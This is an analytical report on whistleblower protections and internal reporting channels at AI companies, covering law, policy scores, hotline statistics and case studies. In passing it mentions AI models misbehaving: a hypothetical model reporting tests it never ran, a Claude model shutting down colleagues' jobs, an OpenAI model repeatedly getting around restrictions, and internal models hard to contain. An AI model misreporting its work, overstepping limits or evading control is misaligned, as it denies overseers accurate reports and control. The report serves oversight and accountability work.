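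Rank-and-file employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, including SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an accountant, for example, believed that the company had hidden an incident or published a false account of the model's safety, the whistleblower law would protect a report to the authorities. It would not clearly protect a report saying only that the model seemed dangerous.

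The Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can probably use the internal channel to report a violation of the law. OpenAI opens its Integrity Line to everyone who works for it, which AIWI took as a sign that OpenAI considers all its employees covered. AIWI's inference may be too generous, since a company can let everyone use a hotline without accepting that they all have the same legal rights.

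Opening the channel to everyone also makes it harder to identify whoever sent an anonymous report than if only a few dozen people could send one. SB 53 does not forbid a company to look for the sender. An employee whom the company identifies may not be protected from retaliation, because protection requires reasonable cause, while using the channel requires only good faith.

A company that ignores these duties risks little from the state. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by an employee could cost the company far more.

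From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The summary should show how often these employees report to the state, but it won't include reports that stay inside a company. An Illinois measure, SB 315, has similar requirements for an anonymous channel and monthly updates.

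### What the European Union adds

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects a wider group than California law does. As the directive requires, the European appendix to OpenAI's policy extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others. The directive also protects people who go to the press in a few situations, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But it covers breaches of EU law, so a strange output that breaks no law may fall outside it.

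Explicit protection for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers lists yearly reminders to workers about the whistleblower policy as one example of a healthy risk culture.

### How the companies score

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points in five groups: access to channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. A company gets 0 wherever the institute has no information. The institute's first *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave 8.35 to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, as a benchmark. The table adds the institute's November 2025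 scores and those from the 2026 index.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In July 2026, Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

Scores have risen since 2025 partly because companies have disclosed more. Meta's score more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026. In that period, the company answered the institute's survey but published no new policy. Google's score also depends heavily on its own description of policies that outsiders cannot read, while most of OpenAI's score is based on a public document.

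Some individual scores look wrong. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. It also gave OpenAI full marks for two deadlines that apply only to misconduct. The overall score appears to be the average of the five parts. If so, counting the deadlines as 0 would reduce OpenAI's score to 4.6, and correcting the score for anonymous communication would bring it back to 4.8. Differences of a few tenths between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between xAI and the top three is too large to explain this way.

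Oversight of the system is the weakest part for almost every company. It covers, for example, whether a company measures how well its channel works, trains people to use it and has outsiders audit it. Of the nine companies, only Meta scored above 0 on anything in this part, receiving 10 for training.

### Is there a true dissent channel?

No AI company has published a process that guarantees employees who disagree both a reasoned answer and an appeal. In the 2026 index, Google received 5 out of 10 for appeals and every other company received 0. Google DeepMind had earlier said that people who filed reports could escalate them if it missed a deadline, but that does not help an employee who receives a wrong answer on time.

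Among the published policies, OpenAI's comes closest to offering a dissent channel, because its review of safety concerns covers how the company made a decision and can reach a committee of the board. But Compliance decides whether to send a concern to the committee, and the employee cannot require it to. OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong if the decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. This is sensible, since most people who disagree with a launch will not have found a serious flaw. But an employee such as an accountant cannot tell whether the reasoning was sound without seeing it, and OpenAI promises to communicate outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

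Anthropic's published channels leave a gap for an employee who thinks a launch is unwise even though the Responsible Scaling Policy allows it. The safety forum takes suggestions, and the anonymous channel takes reports of breaches. The employee can object on Slack, but no published rule requires the person who made the decision to respond. At the US nuclear regulator, a panel reviews staff objections, and staff can appeal the outcome. OpenAI could offer something similar without creating a new body by giving employees who object written reasons and letting them take the answer to its Safety and Security Committee.

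### Do employees know and trust these channels?

Public evidence on these channels is thin. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former employees and contractors interviewed from leading AI companies did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. It gives neither the number of interviewees nor the size of that share. In a separate anonymous survey, also without a stated sample size, one person wrote that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal.

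One former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone had taken the whistleblowing training. If that is true, it could deter potential whistleblowers from taking the training. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to talk to it. Its interviews show that some employees distrust these channels, but not what proportion do at any company.

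In a newer survey, AIWI and Coventry University ask employees of six companies, including Microsoft, what they know about the channels and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to compare companies. Because respondents volunteer, even a large sample could misrepresent the staff as a whole.

Companies could learn more about whether employees feel safe raising concerns by surveying them anonymously. The Future of Life Institute suggests a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". If a large company asked 100 randomly chosen employees and 70 agreed, the true figure would probably be between about 61% and 79%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. Publishing such results would not be unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies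 in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

Employees who distrust internal channels may have good reason. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the successful cases in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower programme in 2021 came from people who had first reported internally. AIWI also says that such people account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. The two figures describe different groups, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Some difference is to be expected, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

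The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the company's lawyers handle the reports. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. That is reasonable advice for an accountant about to accuse a manager of hiding the mislabelled code, but excessive for one who only wants it fixed.

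## What became of reports made inside technology companies?

Companies that investigate staff complaints typically find a little under half of them justified, but very few of those complaints are about how a product behaves. Most of what outsiders know about product warnings inside technology companies comes from people who went public, usually after first reporting the problem internally. Their accounts show how a company can lose or ignore a warning, but not how often this happens.

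### More reports, fewer lawsuits

In 2018 NAVEX, the hotline company that Anthropic uses, gave professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch access to anonymised records of more than 2 million internal reports. The reports came from employees of more than 1,000 listed US companies (Welch and Stubben, 2020, Harvard Business Review) and covered matters such as harassment, theft, workplace safety and false accounting. The professors did not see the text of the reports. They took three measures of how actively each company used its reporting system, including the number of reports, and compared them with the company's later lawsuits and settlements.

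CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) reports results from an early version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less paid in settlements the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Companies whose systems were used more did not have noticeably more employees going to regulators.

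Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, although they should have had more if reports simply reflected how much was going wrong. The professors think this happened because reports let managers deal with problems before they reached a court. But the companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less. A company that treats its staff decently may also receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. Researchers can adjust for a company's age and profits, but it is hard to measure how decently it treats its staff.

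The companies also came from many industries, so the results may not hold for technology firms. Internal Auditor quotes the professors' finding that fast-growing companies were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. Leading AI companies are growing very fast, so a low number of reports at those companies would not be good evidence that they have few problems.

Field evidence on reporting systems is rare, though an experiment could separate cause from effect. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. The researchers warn that a reporting system may make a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

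Welch and Stubben also found that second-hand reports were more useful than first-hand ones for avoiding lawsuits and fines, probably because people report their own small grievances first-hand and other people's serious misconduct second-hand. Reports with few details were useful too. Compliance officers told them that some employees write very little at first to see who replies, and say much more once they trust that person.

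This matters for AI companies because a vague report is easy to reject. If a lawyer writes only that colleagues have stopped trusting a model's summaries, whoever triages the report should ask which colleagues and talk to them. But the evidence comes from complaints about misconduct, where the reporter often knows more than they have written, and an employee who finds a model slightly odd may have nothing to add.

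### What investigators conclude

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations wholly or partly correct, excluding those they had too little information to judge. NAVEX benefits if hotlines look worthwhile. Its data leave out organisations that received fewer than ten reports that year, which may include some where employees are most afraid to report.

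The table shows some of its figures for particular kinds of report, with all organisations pooled together.

| Kind of report | Share of all reports | Share that investigators found correct |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace civility | 7.90% | 48% |
| Data privacy and protection | 5.30% | 74% |
| Harassment | 4.62% | 45% |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 16% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 69% |

Reports about product quality and safety are the category closest to findings about an AI model. Investigators usually confirmed them, but they were very rare. The median organisation received 1.65 reports of all kinds per 100 employees a year, so a company with 1,500 employees could expect about 25. If 0.69% of those were about products, it would receive one roughly every six years. Employees probably raise most product problems with colleagues or through ordinary bug reports, which many organisations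 don't record in the same system as hotline reports. Hotline records are therefore a poor source of a company's findings about its models.

About 28,000 of the reports, or 1.20%, alleged retaliation. Investigators upheld only 16% of those they could judge. That rate is a poor guide to how many complaints were true, because retaliation is hard to prove and the people judging the complaint usually work for the employer. A manager who stops inviting someone to meetings, for example, can always give another reason. Most of the complaints could still have been unfounded. The rate also omits everyone who suffered retaliation and did not report it.

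Investigators also uphold anonymous reports less often than named ones. At the median organisation, the rates were 34% and 50%. One likely reason is that investigators cannot easily ask anonymous reporters questions. Only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, although that was the highest figure in five years.

Investigations have become slower. The median case took 28 days in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and retaliation cases took 35.

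Comparable figures from AI companies would be far more useful. In December 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on how often its reporting channels were used or what resulted. Microsoft's *How to report a concern* states that anyone who retaliates against an employee for raising a concern in good faith can lose their job. The number of people Microsoft has disciplined under that rule would be better evidence of how well it works.

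### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not work on Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. The Decoder (2024) reports that he volunteered to look for its weaknesses in his spare time. His testing was closer to red-teaming than to ordinary use, but nobody had assigned it to him, and he had no say over the product's release.

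In early December 2023, Jones found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model that Copilot Designer used. As he kept testing, he found problems that appeared even without the workaround. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman beside the car. He eventually collected more than 200 troubling images.

Jones told Microsoft, which instructed him to report the weakness to OpenAI himself, and he did. On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board, he wrote that his manager soon told him the legal department wanted the post deleted. The manager promised an explanation by email. Jones deleted the post, but he says the explanation never came, despite his repeated requests over the following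 month.

Jones kept reporting inside the company. He wrote to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer, and in February 2024 posted his findings in an internal forum for communicating with senior leaders, where the post received more than 70,000 views. He first asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, then suggested that it at least add warnings and change its Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

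A Microsoft employee wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general in January, then to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 6 March. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated his efforts and was committed to addressing employees' concerns. It also said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels", although he said he had been reporting to the company for three months.

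Soon after the letters became public, Microsoft's tool began refusing some of the prompts that Jones had complained about, including one for teenagers playing with assault rifles. The Decoder found that other problems remained, such as images of violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company constantly monitored and adjusted its filters. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the changes, but Microsoft may have been working on some of them already.

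OpenAI already knew about the problem Jones found. It had written in October 2023 that innocent prompts could produce suggestive pictures, especially of women. Jones also told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which used the same underlying model, had safeguards that already dealt with many of the problems. Microsoft therefore had evidence that better filters were possible.

Some reports seem to have failed partly because of where they were sent. Jones wrote that messages to the Office of Responsible AI went to five employees, and that people who sent them received no tracking number or deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the tool to the people responsible for it. Jones thought Microsoft should model its AI reporting on its existing, well-developed system for reporting security flaws.

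Microsoft may have been right not to withdraw the product. Jones did not say how often the car-accident prompt went wrong, and his 200 images came from a deliberate search. A count of bad results from a few hundred ordinary prompts would have made the problem easier to judge. The company could also have had a good reason to object to a public letter mentioning an unfixed flaw in a partner's model. But it had little excuse for demanding that Jones delete the letter without telling him why, which made him suspect that it cared mainly about bad publicity.

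### Arturo Béjar and the Instagram survey

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's work on user safety tools until 2015. He returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019, after his teenage daughter received unwanted sexual advances on the app. He learned of the problem at home, as an employee might learn of a fault in an AI model from a relative who uses it.

He and his colleagues then surveyed Instagram's users. About 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days. Meta's public figures on harmful content suggested a much smaller problem, because they counted content that broke the company's rules rather than what users said had happened to them.

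Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other senior executives in October 2021. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg had never replied and that Instagram still lacked an easy way for teenagers to report unwanted advances. Meta answered that many people worked every day to keep young users safe, and that surveys like Béjar's had already led to new features, including warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment.

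Instagram introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers in September 2024. By then dozens of US states had sued Meta over harm to young people, so it is hard to tell how much Béjar's warnings contributed.

Unlike the testers who sensed that GPT-4o was slightly off, Béjar had numbers, and he could write directly to the chief executive. Better evidence and access may help an employee get a hearing, but they did not get Béjar the changes he wanted. Meta could argue that it was responding in its own way, since a company that reads a warning isn't obliged to adopt the writer's solution.

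### Meta's virtual-reality research

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research into children's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked this research.

One of them, former researcher Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in Meta's virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes of the teenager's account. Sattizahn and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, repeated their allegations before a Senate subcommittee that month.

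Meta denied suppressing research. It said the employees had combined a few examples to support a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual-reality division, including young people's safety. On deleted material, it said privacy rules required companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

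A company can approve a study and still rewrite its findings, so the number of approved studies doesn't disprove the allegation. The privacy argument is stronger, but it would not obviously require Meta to discard what the teenager had reported. The team could have deleted the recording and kept a note, without personal details, that a family had described an adult propositioning a child. If Meta kept such a record, producing it would weaken Sattizahn's account considerably.

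At an AI company, an employee's session might contain a customer's private data and also show the model misbehaving. The company might have to delete the session, but an engineer could first describe the behaviour and try to reproduce it with invented data.

Meta's treatment of other critics may also influence what its employees report. Transformer describes how Meta staff publicly denounced *Careless People*, a book by former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams, and how the company used an arbitration clause to stop her promoting it. Although a book about a former employer is very different from an internal finding, an employee who saw that dispute might wonder how Meta would treat someone who reported a serious problem and later left.

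### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The facts of OpenAI's case are disputed. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation. Some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

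*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. The three were safety researchers rather than rank-and-file employees, but their colleagues may still draw conclusions from the dismissals about their own risk.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more detail about what the three had done.

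Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

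Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may be allowed to talk to an outside evaluator and still send it something the company has forbidden. A company may also enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. To judge between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what the researchers sent, what their instructions allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is public.

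The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports the researchers' warning that the dismissals could have a chilling effect. An accountant who has seen a model misbehave may now hesitate to tell an outside evaluator, even one working in OpenAI's offices. They might also hesitate to use an internal channel, although the dispute was about sharing information outside the company.

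OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive. It could tell staff, with examples, what they may share with an invited evaluator and whom to ask when unsure. It could also compare staff reports since October with a sample of sessions, to see whether employees have become less likely to report the mistakes they see.

### The cases that AIWI collected

AIWI identified a larger set of more than 70 cases and had published 22 of them by March 2026, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It used public records and asked the whistleblowers for comments, but did not contact the companies. The table shows the six cases with named whistleblowers.

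| Person and company | Where they first raised it | What happened to them | Effect, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Outside | Left, risking about $2 million in equity | Contributed to pressure for new laws, including California's SB 53 |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook (now Meta) | Outside | Left, then founded a non-profit | Influenced online safety laws in the EU and UK |
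| Jack Poulson, Google | Inside | Resigned after about a month | Helped end a censored search engine for China |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Inside | Dismissed, by her account; resigned, by Google's | Changes to Google's work on AI ethics |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Inside | Won two court cases but remained unemployed | Contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Inside | Still worked at Microsoft | Updates to safety features |

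AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* says that whistleblowers used internal channels first in all six cases, but AIWI's own case list shows this for only four. The list does support AIWI's more cautious finding that most of the named whistleblowers first reported inside their companies. Six cases is a very small sample, but a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers describes the same pattern in Transformer. The journalist writes that almost all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before approaching the press or legislators.

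AIWI also says that every named case had an effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect. It chose cases that had already attracted attention, so its collection is much less likely to include employees who went public and were ignored.

Of the six, Jones is the only one AIWI says kept his job, and his case is the closest to informal testing of an AI model. Kokotajlo's case was largely about an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and Gebru's was about a research paper on the risks of language models. These two cases are better evidence of how companies respond to criticism than of how they handle an employee's report of a faulty answer.

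AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* selected 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026. Sixteen were about AI safety, including six involving OpenAI and five involving xAI. In one, people at OpenAI said the company had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. In another, xAI's safety team had warned colleagues about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and AIWI says nobody acted on the warning.

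AIWI lists all 16 as disclosures to outsiders, so the list does not show how many sources first reported internally. AIWI says the internal channels in the examples it describes were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but it did not ask the companies whether they agreed.

In February 2026, insiders described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had connected to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal material and work out which employees had seen the information. Companies have a legitimate reason to investigate leaks, but employees who know such a tool exists may doubt any promise of anonymity, including one made about an internal reporting channel.

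### Worries that reached Axios

In November 2026, employees' doubts about unreleased models reached the press. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

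The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A model that never reaches the public can still cause harm inside the company that developed it. Employees would be its only ordinary users, so their reports would matter even more than they do before a normal release.

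Two dozen sources are enough to show that more than one or two people were worried, but not how common the worry was at companies with thousands of employees, especially since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. The story also doesn't establish that internal channels had failed, because executives may have heard the same doubts many times and been taking them into account.

### Why the public record is misleading

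An employee whose report leads to a quick fix has no reason to call a journalist, so press coverage tends to miss such reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has a similar gap, although it was written as research. It examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to help governments design an AI whistleblower programme. Such cases can show what whistleblowers want and go through, but they leave out the colleagues whose employers listened.

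Public cases can greatly overstate how often companies mishandle reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports and mishandles 5% of them. If 20% of the mishandled reports become public but only 0.1% of the others do, the public will hear about ten mishandled reports and about one that the company handled well. About 91% of the public cases will be failures, compared with 5% of all reports.

Suppose instead that the company mishandles half of its reports. The public will hear about 100 failures and probably no successes, and more than 99% of the public cases will be failures. Someone reading individual stories would get nearly the same impression of both companies, though one mishandles reports ten times as often. The number of public cases would distinguish them better, but only if employees at both were equally willing to talk.

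Some mishandled reports never become public because the people who made them are afraid, have signed an agreement or have given up. Before 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their equity. AIWI cites an online post claiming that more than 500 former employees had been bound by such agreements and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. A company that frightens its staff could therefore have fewer public cases than one that treats them well.

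Cases that companies publish themselves have the opposite bias. Anthropic chose to describe how Claude Mythos Preview shut down its colleagues' jobs, and OpenAI how it paused a model that kept getting around restrictions. Both accounts are valuable, and neither makes its company look perfect. But a company is much less likely to publish a case in which a manager ignored an employee's warning and the model went on to do harm.

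A full count would avoid both biases. For each release, a company could state how many findings employees reported, how many it confirmed and how many led to a change before launch. The company could do this without identifying anyone or describing any unfixed flaw. The count would still omit problems that employees noticed but did not report, and a company could make it look better by confirming only trivial findings. An outside reviewer could check for this by reading a random sample of the rejected reports.

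## What keeps a company from burying a finding?

A manager may bury a serious finding because delaying a launch would hurt that manager more than launching on time. Burying a finding means keeping it from people who could act on it, by shelving it, rewording it or discouraging the person who made it. Most safeguards either change what the manager stands to lose or give the decision to someone else.

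### The manager's choice

Suppose that a week before a launch, a product manager learns that the new model has been reporting the results of tests it never ran. The manager can pass the finding on and delay the launch by two weeks, or shelve it and launch on time. Everyone at the company will notice a delay and know who asked for it. Launching may never cause harm. If it does, the harm may come months later, when the manager has changed jobs, and a dozen other people will have approved the launch too.

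The figures in this example are illustrative. There is a 20% chance that the flaw is serious, and two weeks are enough to fix it. The delay costs the company $2 million in sales and the manager $20,000 in bonuses and prospects. Launching with a serious flaw costs the company $50 million. It costs the manager $200,000, but only if the company later traces the decision to the manager, which has a 10% chance of happening.

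| Who pays | Cost of delaying | Cost of launching if the flaw is minor (80%) | Average cost of launching if the flaw is serious (20%) | Average cost of launching overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $2 million | $0 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Manager | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $4,000 |

The manager would benefit from launching, even though the company would do better to delay. The manager need not be cynical to launch, because the flaw probably is minor and someone with $20,000 at stake will easily believe that.

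The manager does better by delaying only if:

chance the flaw is serious × chance the company traces the decision × penalty > manager's cost of delay

| Change | Manager's cost of delaying | Manager's average cost of launching | Manager's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $4,000 | Launch |
| Penalty doubles to $400,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | Launch |
| Chance of tracing rises to 60% | $20,000 | $24,000 | Delay |
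| Delay costs the manager only $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | Delay |
| Chance of tracing rises to 30%, and delay costs $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | Delay |

Harsher punishment does little to deter someone from burying a finding if the company is unlikely to find out who did it. If the chance of being identified is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million to work. Punishment can also backfire, since a manager who expects blame for knowing about a flaw has a reason to avoid learning about it, and may ask staff not to put flaws in writing. The company therefore needs to record a finding before the manager sees it.

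The company's interests can differ from the public's in the same way. If the chance of a serious flaw were only 3%, launching would cost the company $1.5 million on average, less than delaying would. The company would launch even if the flaw could also do $200 million of harm to people whom it would never have to compensate. Making managers act in the company's interest would not help those people. Protecting them depends more on the law and on employees who are free to speak publicly.

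### Taking the decision away from the manager

A company can send findings to someone outside the product line, who loses nothing if the launch is late. The best evidence for this comes from aviation, where pilots and controllers sent far more reports to NASA than they had sent to the regulator. That shows that people report more to a neutral recipient, but not that a neutral recipient buries fewer reports.

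The legal department is a poor choice to receive findings, even though lawyers have less to lose from a late launch than product managers do. A written finding can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers have a reason to limit what people write down. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not rule out using attorney–client privilege to keep discussions of a report confidential. That could leave an employee who sues over retaliation without the documents that would prove it.

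Someone who receives findings but loses nothing from a delay might hold up every launch, so they should pass the findings to an executive who answers for both lost sales and harm, and let that executive decide. Staff also need someone else to report to when the usual recipient is part of the problem. Anthropic promises that staff can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is better than having a single recipient, though a board member can also be one of the company's executives.

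A right of appeal to the board helps when the recipient of a report wrongly closes it. Even if nobody uses it, the right can deter managers from shelving a finding, because the person who reported it could go to the directors. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of possible RSP breaches, including those it could not substantiate, so directors can ask why the company dismissed one. One director could agree to answer urgent appeals within two days. There is little evidence that appeals work, since even the US nuclear regulator, which has long offered them, does not appear to have measured how often they correct a mistake.

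If a company blocked releases while a serious finding remained open, a manager could no longer launch by doing nothing about the finding. Somebody would have to close it first. Delay would also become less personal, because colleagues could blame the rule. In the example, the manager would choose to delay once the personal cost of doing so fell below $4,000.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI made a similar promise to block releases based on qualitative signals, but it does not appear to have published how often it has done so. The main weakness of a blocking rule is that a manager who cannot launch with a serious finding open has a reason to call it moderate. Someone outside the product line should therefore set the severity, and the manager should not be able to lower it.

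### Making a buried finding easier to trace

A deadline and a written reason for closing each report make it harder to bury a finding by ignoring it. Employees also learn that the company has closed their report, which they need to know if they want to appeal. In the example, a signed reason would raise the chance of tracing the decision, and if that chance were 60%, the manager would do better to delay.

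People can get around this rule by marking every report "could not reproduce", and a deadline may encourage them to. To discourage that, an outside reviewer could reopen a random sample of closed reports. If the reviewer checks one in ten, a manager who has wrongly closed five reports has a 41% chance of having at least one of them checked.

OpenAI checks on people 30 to 45 days after closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, according to AIWI. A company could similarly revisit a dismissed finding by searching a month of public use for the behaviour. There is little direct evidence for any of this, because no AI company appears to have compared the quality of its decisions before and after requiring written reasons.

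A company can use test reports to check its reporting channel. A small team submits an invented but realistic finding and records how far it gets and how long it takes. If managers cannot tell test reports from real ones, ignoring any report becomes risky. Anthropic does something comparable when it trains a model to misbehave and checks whether its auditors notice, but no AI company appears to have published such a test of its reporting channel.

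A few tests can reveal a badly broken channel but cannot show that a channel is sound. If a company sends one test report a month for a year and all twelve arrive, the channel could still be losing as many as 22% of reports, at the 95% confidence level. Test reports also can't show whether an executive would delay a launch because of a finding, since the team would have to reveal the test before anyone cancelled a real launch. They also take up triage staff's time, though re-sending old, confirmed findings with the details changed would at least give the staff useful practice.

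### Rewards and targets for managers

Cash bounties reward the employee who finds a flaw, but the manager is often the person most tempted to bury it. A company could count well-handled findings in a manager's favour at promotion time, which would offset some of the $20,000 that a delay costs. The evidence for this is indirect, because HCL's experiment rewarded employees rather than their managers, and the Novartis trial changed managers' behaviour without paying them for it.

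Giving each team a target number of reports can hide serious findings, whether the target is high or low.

Suppose a company's triage team can examine 40 reports a week. Staff normally send 30, six of them serious, and the team examines them all. If the company sets a weekly target of 120, staff may meet it by adding 90 trivial reports. The team can then examine only a third of the total, and if it cannot tell which reports matter, it will reach about two of the six serious ones. If the company instead sets a target of ten, and staff drop serious and trivial reports at the same rate, the team will also see about two serious ones.

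It would be better to reward managers for how they handle each finding: whether it reached the right person before the launch, whether the employee got an answer, and whether the manager's account matched the original. The manager controls all of these, and sending in more reports doesn't improve any of them. A manager whose team found nothing would earn no reward, but would have no reason to invent a finding.

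### Letting staff read what the public cannot

A company can also leave out findings when it describes its own risks to the public. As an unusual safeguard against this, Anthropic lets some of its employees read the passages it removes from its public risk reports. The practice began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which the company finalised in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic showed the removed text to its technical employees, METR and its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It asked METR and the team whether the redactions were appropriate.

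Anthropic said it removed text that would help people misuse the models, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It gave technical staff the same access for the Claude Opus 4.6 report and the Claude Mythos Preview report. It then extended access in its RSP to all staff with regular clearance, but narrowed it again in July 2026. Anthropic must now share the complete text with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

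Staff who read the unredacted report can notice when a redaction hides an embarrassment instead of a secret, when a redacted passage contradicts the public text, or when a claim contradicts their own experience. For example, an engineer who knows that a monitor was off for a month will notice if the report describes it as always on. An executive who wants to mislead the public must therefore expect many colleagues to know.

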